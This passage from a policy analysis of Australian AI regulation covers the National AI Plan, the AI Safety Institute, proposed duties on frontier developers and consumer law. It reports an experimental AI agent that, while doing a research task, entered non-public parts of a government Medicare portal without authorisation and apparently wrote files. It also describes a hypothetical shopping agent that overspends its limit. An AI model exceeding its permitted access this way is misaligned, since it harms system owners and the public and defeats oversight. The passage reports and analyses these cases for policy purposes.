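The August report included a separate draft recommendation that the government pause work on the guardrails until agencies had finished their gap analyses. Chalmers was already sympathetic. He said his government was "overwhelmingly focused on capabilities and opportunities, not just guardrails", as quoted in the National Law Review's *Australian Privacy Law* (2025).

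By the time the Commission delivered its final report, the government had published the National AI Plan and dropped the guardrails, so the Commission removed its recommendation to pause them. Its advice on last resorts instead cites the guardrails and the EU's AI Act as examples of economy-wide laws that should have to pass the test.

In December the Commission also slightly relaxed its test for AI-specific rules. In August it had supported them only where a technology-neutral rule was not feasible. It now also supported them where a technology-neutral rule was feasible but could not adequately reduce the risk.

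More than 700 submissions arrived between the two reports. Business groups generally favoured waiting for the gap analyses, while unions, children's charities and several AI safety groups did not. In The Policymaker's *Making AI safe, responsible and productive for Australia*, critics argued that delay could expose people to significant harm. The ADM+S Centre, a university research centre on automated decisions, told the Commission that existing laws are extremely hard to apply to AI systems because the systems are so complex and opaque, and that an overarching law was needed to make those laws work. As a compromise, the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney proposed a quick gap analysis to guide reform of the most important laws while work on the guardrails continued.

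The Commission replied that nobody could say how the guardrails would fit with other laws until agencies had examined those laws. That is a fair objection to the 2024 draft, but a weaker one to the institute's compromise, which would have produced at least a rough analysis before Parliament voted.

The Commission called the reviews urgent but set no deadline for them. It knew of three completed reviews, by the health department, the Therapeutic Goods Administration and the Treasury. The Reserve Bank and the banking regulator were monitoring AI but had not announced public reviews. Yet the Commission expected the reviews to cover most areas of civil and criminal law. AI-specific rules have to wait for the reviews, so an agency that never starts one could hold up a rule indefinitely.

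### The Coalition senators' dissent

McGrath and Reynolds proposed nearly the same order nine months before the Commission's interim report. They did not necessarily oppose an AI Act, but wanted Parliament to use one only for gaps that amending existing laws could not close. They argued that an Act would inevitably hold back private companies while productivity was barely growing. They cited the Financial Services Council, the Governance Institute of Australia, and DIGI, which represents digital platforms. Two of the three represent industries that an Act would have regulated.

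The senators saw no need to list high-risk uses, or to include general-purpose models in such a list, because good principles would already cover anything that belonged on it. That is logical, but it would leave businesses without the certainty that a list offers. The senators also opposed treating all AI that affects people's rights at work as high-risk, and disagreed with a submitter who had called the monitoring of keystrokes and emails dehumanising. They did support applying work health and safety law to AI, provided the danger to health or safety was real.

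The rest of the dissent is harder to reconcile with this restraint. McGrath and Reynolds described AI as an unprecedented threat to privacy and cyber security, and complained that Australia had almost no regulation of large language models. They quoted the industry department's admission that existing laws did not adequately prevent harm, and called the government's inaction "a disgrace". If existing laws are that weak, a plan to rely on them needs a list of amendments, which the senators did not offer.

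### The National AI Plan

In December 2025 Labor ministers adopted a policy closer to the Coalition's dissent than to the report their own senators had signed. Tim Ayres, the industry minister, and Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, presented it as an expression of Labor values, and promised to judge it by how widely people shared the benefits. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources organised the Plan around three goals, each with three actions:

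- *Capture the opportunities*, by building infrastructure such as data centres, supporting Australian AI companies and researchers, and attracting investment.
- *Spread the benefits*, by helping small businesses adopt AI, training workers and improving public services.
- *Keep Australians safe*, by reducing harms, promoting responsible practice and working with other countries on standards.

To track progress, the government would draw on sources such as the Bureau of Statistics, Jobs and Skills Australia and a tracker of AI adoption by businesses. These can show whether companies are using AI and how jobs are changing, but the Plan does not list a register of harms caused by AI among its sources.

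The Plan sets out its regulatory policy in its safety chapter, also published online by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources as *Keep Australians safe*. The chapter's central claim is that Australia has "strong existing, largely technology-neutral legal frameworks" that can apply to AI. Each regulator remains responsible for its own field, and the government changes particular laws as problems emerge. Examples include clearer consumer law, a modernised Privacy Act and possible restrictions on "nudify" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nude images. Businesses would get voluntary guidance, which by then had condensed the ten voluntary guardrails into six practices, but the chapter does not mention the mandatory guardrails.

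The government argued that this approach was flexible, used regulators' existing expertise and let ministers act quickly against specific threats. It also promised that it "will not hesitate to intervene" if bad actors or broader harms required more regulation.

The Plan is looser than the Commission's test. The Commission wanted an explicit commitment to use AI-specific rules only as a last resort, and published reviews to show when they had become necessary. The government promised neither, so a minister could introduce an AI-specific law tomorrow or wait for years without contradicting the Plan.

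### The AI Safety Institute

The Plan depends heavily on the new AI Safety Institute to notice when existing laws stop working. Ministers announced the Institute, which is part of the industry department, shortly before the Plan. The government later put its funding at A$29.8 million over four years, followed by A$7.9 million a year.

Australia's AI Safety Institute tests and analyses new models, focusing on the most advanced, and gives regulators technical advice. It covers both "upstream" risks, which come from how companies build and train models, and "downstream" harms, which people suffer when someone uses a system. It also monitors how Australians use AI and what goes wrong, and existing regulators are supposed to report gaps in the law to it. The Institute represents Australia in an international network of similar bodies, whose joint tests have examined how models perform in different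 languages and whether AI agents leak data or help with fraud.

The Institute cannot make rules or punish anyone. It has signed memorandums of understanding with leading AI developers, but these are not normally legally binding, so its access to models probably depends on the companies' goodwill. It is also part of the department responsible for the Plan's first goal, attracting AI investment. The Plan promises regulators "independent advice", but the Institute lacks the independence of a body set up by its own Act.

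Early descriptions suggested a stronger role for the Institute. Ayres and Charlton (2025), in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, promised that it would be able to ensure that companies complied with Australian law. The Plan instead gave it the job of supporting the regulators who do this. The Australian Council of Trade Unions welcomed the Plan. Its assistant secretary, Joseph Mitchell, expected the Institute to help ensure that products complied with the law before they went on the market, but the Institute's published functions do not let it hold back a product.

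### The answer to the Senate committee

The Australian Government confirmed in its April 2026 response to the Senate committee that the Institute "will not be a regulator".

The committee's first three recommendations called for an AI Act and set out what it should cover. The government grouped them with nine others, including recommendations on workplace safety and election material, under the heading of AI safety and regulation, instead of answering each one separately as is usual. It did not explicitly accept or reject any of the three. It repeated the Plan's statement that policy would "continue to build on Australia's robust existing legal and regulatory frameworks" and listed reforms already under way.

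The government clearly meant that there would be no AI Act, but it did not respond to the committee's reasons for wanting one, such as the risk that sector-by-sector reform would leave rules inconsistent. It wrote that "a comprehensive regulatory approach is essential", which is close to what the committee had argued, but did not explain how separate amendments would amount to one. It also did not address the definition of high-risk AI or the status of general-purpose models, presumably because both questions mattered only if there was an Act.

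The government did not reply separately to the Coalition's dissent because, it said, the Coalition had commented on the recommendations without proposing alternatives. By then, however, the two sides agreed on the main point.

### Countries that chose a similar course

The Productivity Commission surveyed the 38 members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Places without an AI-specific law accounted for 49 per cent of the group's economic output, places with a broad one for 35 per cent, and places with a narrow one for the rest. The 49 per cent includes countries where a bill was before parliament, so not all of them had decided against an AI law.

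New Zealand's approach is the closest match. In 2024 its government decided to rely on existing laws rather than a separate AI Act, and to regulate further only to help innovation or deal with acute risks. It kept this light-touch approach in its July 2025 AI strategy, and the Commission found no AI bill before the New Zealand parliament.

**Singapore** has relied mainly on voluntary guidance. It published a governance framework for companies in 2019 and another for generative AI in 2024, and developed AI Verify, software that companies can use to test their own systems. Its binding rules tend to target a single harm, as with its 2024 ban on deepfakes of election candidates. Australia similarly combines guidance with targeted offences, and has an agreement with Singapore to cooperate on AI.

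**Japan** passed an AI law in 2025, mainly to promote the technology. The law created a headquarters led by the prime minister to set national AI policy, and requires companies to cooperate with that policy. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and issue guidance. The Commission concluded that the law imposes minimal responsibilities and has no enforcement measures. A similar Act in Australia would have given the Senate committee the single statute it wanted, but it would have done little of what the committee sought.

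The United Kingdom has tried relying on existing laws first for longer than Australia, so its experience is the most useful. Since 2023 it has asked existing regulators to apply common principles to AI within their own fields. The Commission found an AI bill in the British Parliament, but it was a private member's bill, a type that seldom becomes law.

In September 2026, after ten evidence sessions and more than 70 written submissions, the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). It found that many laws might apply to AI but that the overall picture was "patchy and confused". Many regulators were responsible for parts of the problem, and none coordinated the rest. Large developers could pass liability to the businesses that used their systems, although those businesses were often less able to prevent harm. People harmed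 by AI could therefore be left without a remedy. The committee wanted an AI Bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses, and gave the example of software that profiled prisoners in ways that disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic people.

The British government is free to reject these recommendations. The committee's task was also to look for risks to rights, so it was more likely to find them than to measure what an Act would cost. But Australia has no national equivalent of Britain's Human Rights Act, so if existing law leaves gaps in Britain, Australians have at least as much reason to expect gaps in theirs, particularly when a government agency uses AI.

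### Criticism of the Plan and the government's reply

The Group of Eight, which represents leading research universities, praised the Plan's breadth. IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* described legal and academic experts as divided, with some praising the focus on innovation and others doubting that existing laws were adequate. One expert quoted in Scimex's *Expert Reaction* noted that safety appeared only in the last three of the nine actions, and worried about the message this sent to global technology companies.

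The most substantial criticism came on the day of publication from three legal academics, one of whom, Kimberlee Weatherall, had helped the department with the guardrails. In *Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) argued that the government was avoiding major legal change because its main aim was to attract data centre investment. They said the decision was out of step with other countries, including South Korea and Japan, and with public opinion, since more than 75 per cent of Australians wanted AI regulation.

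Neither comparison is decisive, because a person who wants AI regulated might be content with a tougher consumer law, and Japan's Act is too weak to make Australia look like an outlier. The academics' best argument is that the government was relying on laws it had promised to fix but had not yet fixed. The unfinished reforms they listed covered privacy, consumer protection, automated decisions by government, copyright, and a "digital duty of care" that would make online platforms responsible for preventing harm. They said the claim that Australia's legal framework was strong would be more credible if the Plan had explained when these reforms would be finished.

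The Australian Government came closest to a reply in its April 2026 response, which pointed to progress. In 2024, Parliament had outlawed sharing sexual deepfakes without consent. It had also passed a first round of privacy reform, which from 10 December 2026 requires organisations to explain in their privacy policies how they use personal information in substantially automated decisions that affect people's rights or interests. But a new framework for automated decisions in government services was still in development, the government had only committed to legislating a duty of care, and ministers were considering feedback on copyright. The government was also still considering a 2022 review's proposal to let people ask how an organisation made an automated decision about them.

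So the record supports the government's argument about speed only for narrow problems that almost everybody agrees about, such as deepfakes. Broader reforms, which someone rejected by a hiring program would need, have moved slowly. An AI Act could have been just as slow, but the academics argue only that the government cannot cite the strength of existing laws before the broader reforms are made.

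The government has since added to the arrangements in the Plan. In July 2026 it announced an office to coordinate AI regulation, according to iTnews' *Australia to establish government AI office*. The office addresses one of the faults that the British committee found in the UK's system. In November, after an AI agent broke into the Medicare portal, the government proposed a safety regulator, as reported in iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. The accompanying duties would apply to frontier AI companies, so a supermarket chain that screens CVs with software would remain under existing laws.

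## The case for duties on the companies that build the most advanced models

When the National AI Plan came out in December 2025, ministers thought existing regulators could deal with AI. By November 2026 they were promising binding duties for the companies that build the most advanced models, and a new regulator to enforce them. The argument for these duties is that developers can see some dangers before anyone else can. A supermarket chain can monitor how its hiring software treats applicants, but only the developer knows what an unreleased model is doing inside the developer's systems, and no Australian regulator has the specific job of asking about it.

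### The Medicare portal incident

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an experimental AI agent to research how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. Albanese said that on 18 June the agent entered non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Services Australia, which administers Medicare payments, runs this website and publishes totals from health programs there for anyone to download. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said it used the model only for internal training and evaluation, without the full safeguards of its public products, and had not authorised the agent's actions.

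Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government has found evidence that the agent reached anyone's medical records, but their accounts otherwise differ. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's account, the agent accessed aggregate statistics and the names of internal files. Albanese said that it had also written files to an internal server, which would be more serious because whoever can write to a server may be able to change what is on it. Investigators were still examining that claim in late September. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) cites a Guardian report that the agent also reached three other systems that month.

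OpenAI learned of the incident in August. On 10 September it sent a short email to a public mailbox at Services Australia, which told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency, on 15 September. Albanese told the public on 24 September and criticised the company's response, as Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. Of the fourteen weeks between the access and the announcement, twelve passed before OpenAI notified the government and two passed afterwards. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and text messages that show delays among officials too.

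OpenAI apologised on 29 September and admitted it should have responded better. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later apologised to the parliamentary inquiry into AI. The government ordered departments to review the security of their outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). The Directorate's cyber security centre issued an alert, *Risks of AI misalignment to Australian organisations*, with advice on protecting against misaligned AI, meaning systems that act in ways their developers did not intend.

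Albanese called the direct effects minor, so the damage done is a weak argument for new law. The government's case depends more on how the incident came about. No Australian had bought the agent, no regulator could have inspected it, and the government found out only because OpenAI chose to write to it. The same would have been true if the agent had reached patient records.

### A change of policy that began before the breach

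The government had already begun to move away from the Plan. In a speech at the University of Sydney on 15 July, Albanese announced national AI Standards, which a new Office of AI in his department would draft. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* quotes his warning against "subcontracting our national sovereignty and security to the control of foreign monopolies". He expected legislation in early 2027.

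Party politics partly explains the timing. Inside Story reported that some in Labor wanted minimal regulation and legal exemptions to attract frontier companies, while others wanted tight restrictions. Anthony Albanese set out a position between the two just before the party's national conference. He argued that Australia had to set its terms before the companies built what they wanted, because it would be too late to renegotiate afterwards. At that stage the terms were mostly about data centres. In a release from Albanese, Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, said AI needed a "clear and enforceable social licence".

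On 18 September the ABC reported that the proposed safety standards would cover frontier models and could require companies to report "rogue" incidents. In *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws*, a newsletter linking to that report, cmwlsn (2026) wrote that experts had long pressed for such rules but the subject "had not really been raised yet".

The ABC's report appeared six days before the public heard about the breach but eight days after OpenAI's email, so some officials knew of the incident by then. It is not clear whether the people drafting the standards were among them. A consultation of this kind usually takes longer than a week to prepare, so they were probably considering frontier rules already. The breach made the government's plans firmer. Within seven weeks of announcing it, ministers had gone from consulting on safety rules to promising a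 regulator that could impose penalties, and were considering a new criminal offence.

### What the rapid review recommended

The government ordered the rapid review on the day it disclosed the breach. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* asked for advice on when companies and agencies should report AI incidents, how agencies should share information, what obligations AI companies have to the government during an incident, whether current offences and penalties were sufficient, and how to protect government networks. PM&C led the work with several agencies, including the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia, whose portal the agent had entered. The government announced no independent chair.

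PM&C found that OpenAI had disclosed the incident too late and in the wrong way, though the company had cooperated constructively since. It also criticised the government's response. Agencies had well-tested procedures for dealing with malicious hackers, but these did not suit an AI agent acting without anyone's instructions. Officials were unsure whether the incident was new, so nobody considered its wider consequences early. Richard Marles, the defence minister, told reporters that the report showed Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections in place". His comment left out the report's advice to replace old technology and connect fewer government systems to the internet.

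The government accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November, but none of them creates a legal duty for a company. The table groups the main ones by what the government committed to.

| Subject | What the reviewers recommended | What follows from acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Working with AI companies (recommendations 1 and 2) | Exchange information and staff with frontier developers, and encourage them to do research and safety work in Australia | The government must try; companies may decline |
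| Reporting (3 and 4) | Mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a set time, and protections for those who disclose incidents or near misses | Officials only consider or explore these |
| Criminal law (8) | Criminal penalties for the worst breaches of regulation, and a "failure to prevent" offence | Officials only consider options |
| Testing | More capacity for research and evaluation at the AI Safety Institute | The Institute considers what it needs |
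| Crisis plans | A check of how AI could change the hazards that national plans cover | Agencies report by the end of 2026 |
| Government systems | AI training for staff, stronger basic defences and fewer systems exposed to the internet | Agencies act on their own systems |

Only the recommendations on reporting and criminal law could lead to duties for companies, and they create opposing incentives. The fourth recommendation is modelled on Australia's "limited use" rules, which Parliament enacted in 2024. To get information quickly, those rules generally stop regulators from using what an organisation says against it when it voluntarily tells the cyber agencies that it has been hacked. A criminal offence gives the same company a reason to stay quiet, or at least to call its lawyers first. Protected reporting and a criminal offence can coexist if the law protects only the report itself and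 leaves prosecutors free to gather other evidence, but any bill would have to make that clear.

Under Australia's main computer crime offences, prosecutors generally have to show that a person meant to gain access and knew that they had no permission. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended what the agent did. Under a failure-to-prevent offence, the company's liability would depend instead on whether it had taken reasonable steps to stop its model from doing harm. Australia already has a similar offence for foreign bribery, under which a company can be guilty when someone acting for it pays a bribe, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent this.

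Courts know what good anti-bribery procedures look like, but "reasonable steps" would be harder to judge for a model whose developers cannot fully predict its behaviour. Published safety frameworks and outside tests, which the government has proposed separately, would give courts something to measure a company against. Tony Burke, the minister for home affairs and cyber security, argued that nobody should be able to claim they "didn't know the computer was loaded". If Parliament created the offence, Australia would be the first country to make AI companies liable in this way, according to Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm*.

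The Guardian reported that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the June incident. According to Information Age, Albanese did not answer directly when reporters asked whether this was because the company had not technically broken the law.

### The six proposed duties

The government announced six duties on the day it released the recommendations. It proposed them as part of the AI Standards, and they go further than the review, which asked officials only to consider compulsory reporting. A frontier AI company operating in Australia would have to:

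1. *Keep security controls in place at every stage of development and deployment.* OpenAI was still developing the June agent, so a rule limited to products on sale would have missed it.
2. *Identify and manage serious risks* associated with its models.
3. *Notify the Australian government rapidly* when an incident occurs.
4. *Allow independent evaluation* of its models. Officials say the AI Safety Institute would carry out these assessments.
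5. *Maintain and publish safety and security frameworks.* In such a document, a company typically explains how it tests a model for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them.
6. *Respond to updated standards* as the technology changes.

A new regulator would enforce the duties. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) describes it as a "targeted" body that could impose significant penalties. Information Age adds that companies could face these penalties for refusing to allow independent checks or failing to notify quickly. The AI Safety Institute, which lacks these enforcement powers, would do the testing.

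The third duty would probably have made the most difference in the Medicare case. OpenAI knew of the incident in August, so with a deadline of a few days the Australian government would have heard weeks sooner. But a deadline that runs from when the company finds out would not have shortened the period between June and August, when OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. Only the first two duties could shorten that period, and only if the rules require companies to monitor their models during training and testing. The Guardian reported that Albanese did not directly answer a question about whether the incident would have breached the proposed laws.

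The fourth duty depends on having enough qualified testers. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where these testers were in the government's plan. The Institute's budget would have to cover its other work as well as evaluations of models from several companies, which might each release new versions every few months. The testers would also need access to models before release, which companies usually guard closely. The review asked the Institute to work out what capacity it needs, which suggests that officials did not yet know.

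### What the government has not decided

The biggest gap is the definition of a frontier AI company. If the term covers only developers of the most advanced models, a company could leave the category when a rival releases something better, even though its own model is no safer. Lawmakers elsewhere have based their definitions on the computing power used in training, the developer's revenue, or both. A computing threshold is easy to check but needs regular revision, because developers keep getting more out of the same amount of computing. A revenue threshold spares start-ups but could exempt a small or state-funded laboratory that builds a powerful model.

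The meaning of "operating in Australia" is also unclear. OpenAI has Australian customers, so it almost certainly operates there. A developer that publishes its models for anyone to download may have no office, customers or income in the country, even though thousands of Australians use them. An agent belonging to a company with no Australian business could still enter an Australian server. A regulator can fine such a company but may be unable to collect the money.

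The reviewers' second recommendation was meant to address this weakness. It was to encourage frontier companies to do research, training and safety work in Australia, which would give the government more leverage over them. The companies would also gain leverage, because Australia would have something to lose if they left. The government says the duties are good for investment because companies prefer places where the public trusts AI, but it has offered little evidence for this so far.

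Ministers have yet to say what would count as an incident, how quickly a company would have to report one, or how large the penalties would be. The third recommendation mentions "misaligned behaviour", which could cover anything from an agent entering a government server to a chatbot ignoring an instruction. A broad definition could leave officials with too many trivial reports, but a narrow one might exclude the next unusual case.

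Ministers plan to introduce the legislation in 2027 but have not set a date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). The government does not control the Senate. Until the law takes effect, a company that has another such incident has no specific duty under the new scheme to report it.

### The joint committee

The Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which Parliament had appointed before the breach became public, was working over the same months. According to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026), its remit began with innovation, productivity and the barriers to adopting AI, and also covered cyber security, national security and whether existing laws were adequate. Written submissions closed on 14 September, ten days before Albanese announced the breach, so most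 people who wrote to the committee could not have discussed it.

The committee still had time to question witnesses, and Kwon's apology was part of its evidence. The government's fourth duty includes the independent safety checks that the committee urged in its October letter to Albanese.

The committee's final report, tabled on 24 November, recommended a regulator, which the government had already promised. It also made recommendations on work, copyright and data centres. On safety, the report matters more as support in Parliament for a bill that ministers had promised than as a source of new ideas.

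That support may matter more now than it did in 2024. The dissenting Coalition senators opposed an AI Act that year but complained that Australia had almost no regulation of large language models. Duties that apply only to the developers of such models would address that complaint without the economy-wide law the senators rejected. The Greens and David Pocock wanted broader rules, so they may be harder to negotiate with.

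### How the duties compare with American and European rules

Three American states have passed laws aimed at the same companies. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, with stricter ones for those that pose "systemic risk", in practice the most powerful. The stricter rules have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking them since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can comply.

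| Proposed Australian duty | American states | EU, for models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Security controls at every stage | California: the company's framework must cover how it protects unreleased models from theft or tampering | Adequate cyber security for the model and the hardware it runs on |
| Manage serious risks | California: assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including from a company's internal use of its models | Assess and reduce systemic risks |
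| Notify incidents rapidly | California: 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York: 72 hours | Without undue delay; the code sets limits of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Allow independent evaluation | Illinois: yearly independent audits from 2028. California and New York: no such duty | The developer tests its own model, and the Commission can evaluate it too |
| Publish a framework | Required in California and New York | Companies that sign the code write one and give it to the Commission |
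| Respond to new standards | California: review the framework every year | The Commission can revise the threshold |

California's law covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 calculations, and its main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above 500 million US dollars. New York uses the same revenue figure, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's figure, poses systemic risk, and it has no revenue test. Australian ministers could adopt any of these thresholds.

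Despite the shared vocabulary, there is an important difference in what a company must report. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than a billion dollars of damage. Most of the incidents that companies must report there involve death, injury or such a catastrophe. The agent in the Medicare portal hurt nobody, so although SB 53 had been in force for more than five months by then, it probably did not require OpenAI to report the incident to anyone. Under an Australian law copied from California's, Albanese might therefore still have had to wait for the same email. The review's third recommendation, which refers to "agentic cyber incidents", would cover the case directly.

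European law might not have covered it either, since the AI Act applies mainly to models that companies put on the market, and the June agent was experimental. But the EU deals better with foreign companies, because a developer based outside the EU must normally appoint a representative inside it whom the Commission can contact and hold to account. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, as they can for high-risk systems. California's maximum is 1 million US dollars per violation, which is very little for a company with billions in revenue. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, thinks even large fines don't work against companies this rich, and wants the people who run them to be criminally liable.

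Australia's fourth duty looks stronger than what most of these laws require. The closest match is Illinois's audits, which *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, described as the first required by any state. An auditor hired by the company would check whether it complied with the law and its own promises. A government institute that tests the model itself could find a danger the company had never written down, but it needs the staff and computing power to do so. However, California protects employees who report dangers at their own company, and none of Australia's six duties does. The review's fourth recommendation might lead to something similar, since it mentions disclosures by developers "and others".

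The US federal government has no comparable statute. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

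A second federal arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, is also voluntary. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026).

American officials can therefore put heavy pressure on these companies, but mostly case by case. Australia cannot copy this approach, because it does not control the export of the models. If American officials found a danger, Australia would learn of it only if they or the company chose to pass it on. This is a fair argument for requiring companies to report to Australia directly.

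### What the duties leave out

The strongest criticism of the government's plan is that duties on a few foreign developers do little for most Australians. Most will never encounter an experimental agent from a frontier laboratory, but they may well apply for a job through screening software or take bad advice from a health app. Academics at the ADM+S Centre made a similar point about the July announcement, before the frontier duties existed. They called the standards a good starting point but said that much more work was needed on misinformation, deepfakes, propaganda and health apps that put people at risk.

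The government's reply is that it is dealing with everyday harms separately. A group of ministers published a list of AI safety priorities in the week after Albanese's speech. They included:

- a digital duty of care for online services
- a second round of privacy reform
- AI safety at work
- consumer risks, such as shops that use surveillance data to set a price for each customer
- a framework for automated decisions by federal agencies.

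The Attorney-General's Department names the minister responsible for some of these tasks and says the list is not exhaustive. Fraser (2026), writing for the ADM+S Centre, welcomed the renewed energy but criticised the message the list sent.

Dividing the work this way is reasonable because discrimination law would not have kept OpenAI's agent out of a government server, and a rule about testing models for dangerous abilities would not govern how a supermarket treats job applicants. A high threshold for these duties would also avoid the main fault of the 2024 guardrails, which could have covered a university team adapting a free model or a plumber using a chatbot.

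The weakness is the timing. Ministers promise to legislate the frontier duties in 2027, while several items on the July list are reforms the government had been promising for years and now undertakes to "examine", "develop" or "consult" on. If the frontier bill passes first, it will not help someone rejected by a hiring program, and ministers will be under less pressure to finish the other reforms.

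The division also leaves out a connection between the two problems. Many ordinary products run on a frontier company's model, and the business selling the product often cannot see how its supplier trained that model or where it fails. The EU requires developers of general-purpose models to tell such businesses about a model's capabilities and limits. The eighth of the 2024 guardrails would have done the same in Australia, but the six duties include no equivalent. Adding one would cost little, because the companies concerned already have to document their models in Europe, and it would help the Sydney firm that wants to know whether the model behind its CV tool treats women fairly.

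Supporters of the Productivity Commission's approach might object because the government proposed AI-specific law without first publishing an analysis of the gap it would fill. The rapid review analysed some of that gap when it considered criminal offences and reporting rules, and the June incident is reasonable evidence that it is unclear how existing law applies when an AI agent does something nobody intended. There is less evidence for the duties on frameworks and risk management, which are justified mainly by the expectation of worse incidents. PM&C pointed to similar cases that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed outside Australia, and considered more of them likely.

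## Whether existing laws cover the harms

The duties planned for frontier companies would leave ordinary AI products under Australia's existing laws. Agencies and committees have now examined most of those laws field by field, roughly as the Productivity Commission wanted, and found that their wording usually covers harms from AI. The clearest gaps they identified were in election law, which barely covers political deepfakes, and in privacy law, which exempts most small businesses. People harmed by AI also often cannot find out what the software did, and courts have rarely had to decide how the existing laws apply to it.

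### Misleading and faulty products

The Australian Consumer Law bans misleading conduct by businesses, guarantees that goods and services meet a basic standard, and makes manufacturers pay when unsafe goods injure people. Treasury published a discussion paper on AI and this law in October 2024, took submissions for four weeks and held two roundtables. A year later, its *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (2025) found the law "generally well adapted" to the risks of AI.

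One strength of the Australian Consumer Law is that a business can break it without meaning to. If an airline's chatbot invents a refund policy, the airline has probably misled its customers, however carefully it chose the chatbot. Some people told Treasury that this rule might discourage small firms from using AI, since chatbots make things up. Treasury refused to soften the rule, but noted that a small firm may have a claim against the chatbot's supplier. The law's consumer guarantees cover most business purchases under A$100,000, so a firm that pays A$1,000 a month for an unreliable chatbot can seek a remedy.

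Treasury was less sure how to classify AI products. The law treats each purchase as either a good or a service, and the two carry different guarantees. In 2016 the Federal Court held that software downloaded from Valve, an American games company, was a good, though some of the data bundled with it might not be. A chatbot that runs entirely on its developer's computers could well be a service. The distinction matters most when someone gets hurt, because manufacturers are liable for safety defects only in goods. Ministers can also order recalls only of goods, and can set safety standards only for goods and a few related services, such as installation and delivery.

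The definition of a manufacturer, someone who "grows, extracts, produces, processes or assembles goods", also fits software badly. Treasury suggested changing both definitions to mention digital products. It also thought manufacturers' defences might need technical changes. One defence is that the defect did not exist when the manufacturer supplied the goods. That defence makes little sense if the manufacturer keeps updating them.

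Treasury was more tentative about psychological harm. Some submissions warned of chatbots that encourage self-harm. No court has applied the safety-defect rules to psychological harm, and the Act's definition of personal injury excludes mental distress that is not a recognised psychiatric illness. Treasury cited an academic argument that courts might allow such claims in an appropriate case.

The overall finding offers limited reassurance because Treasury treated several of the hardest questions as outside its scope. It did not consider in detail whether software needs its own guarantees, or whether the burden of proof is fair to people who buy complex software. It also relied heavily on submissions, which can show that businesses and lawyers think the law's wording is broad enough, but not how often people with faulty AI products get refunds.

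The government's October 2025 reply (Treasury, 2025) proposed consulting the states on minor changes and reviewing the law again as AI agents develop. In November 2025, federal and state ministers decided to make larger changes to consumer law in general. They agreed to outlaw unfair trading practices and let regulators penalise businesses that breach the consumer guarantees, for example by refusing a refund they owe. *Landmark reforms to stop unfair trading and strengthen consumer guarantees* (Consumer Policy Research Centre, 2025) called this the most significant strengthening of the law since 2011.

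A ban on unfair practices could matter for AI because people can be manipulated without being told anything false. The consumer group CHOICE, in *Sign the petition for safe, fair and accountable AI*, warns of prices set for individuals using their personal data and of designs that nudge people into decisions they would not otherwise make. In February, the Justice and Equity Centre complained in its *Submission from consumer advocates on Treasury's consultation on unfair trading practices* (2026) that the government's draft contained no general ban, but the bill ministers introduced in April proposed a general protection.

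### A birthday present bought by an AI agent

Shopping agents are a harder test of Treasury's conclusion. In a June 2026 speech, a minister imagined asking one for "a birthday present for a 10‑year‑old who likes science" (Treasury, 2026). The agent could search, compare products, check reviews and pay.

Suppose a mother in Brisbane pays for an AI shopping agent, gives it her card details and sets a limit of A$80. It buys a chemistry set that costs A$190 and is meant for teenagers. The purchase is probably binding. Under federal law on electronic transactions, a contract is not invalid just because no human reviewed what the software did. Australian courts have yet to settle whether an agent that ignores its instructions still binds its user, but the retailer would have a strong argument that it does, because it didn't know about her limit. If the set works and matches its description, the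 retailer owes her nothing, because consumer law gives no right to a refund for a purchase the buyer regrets.

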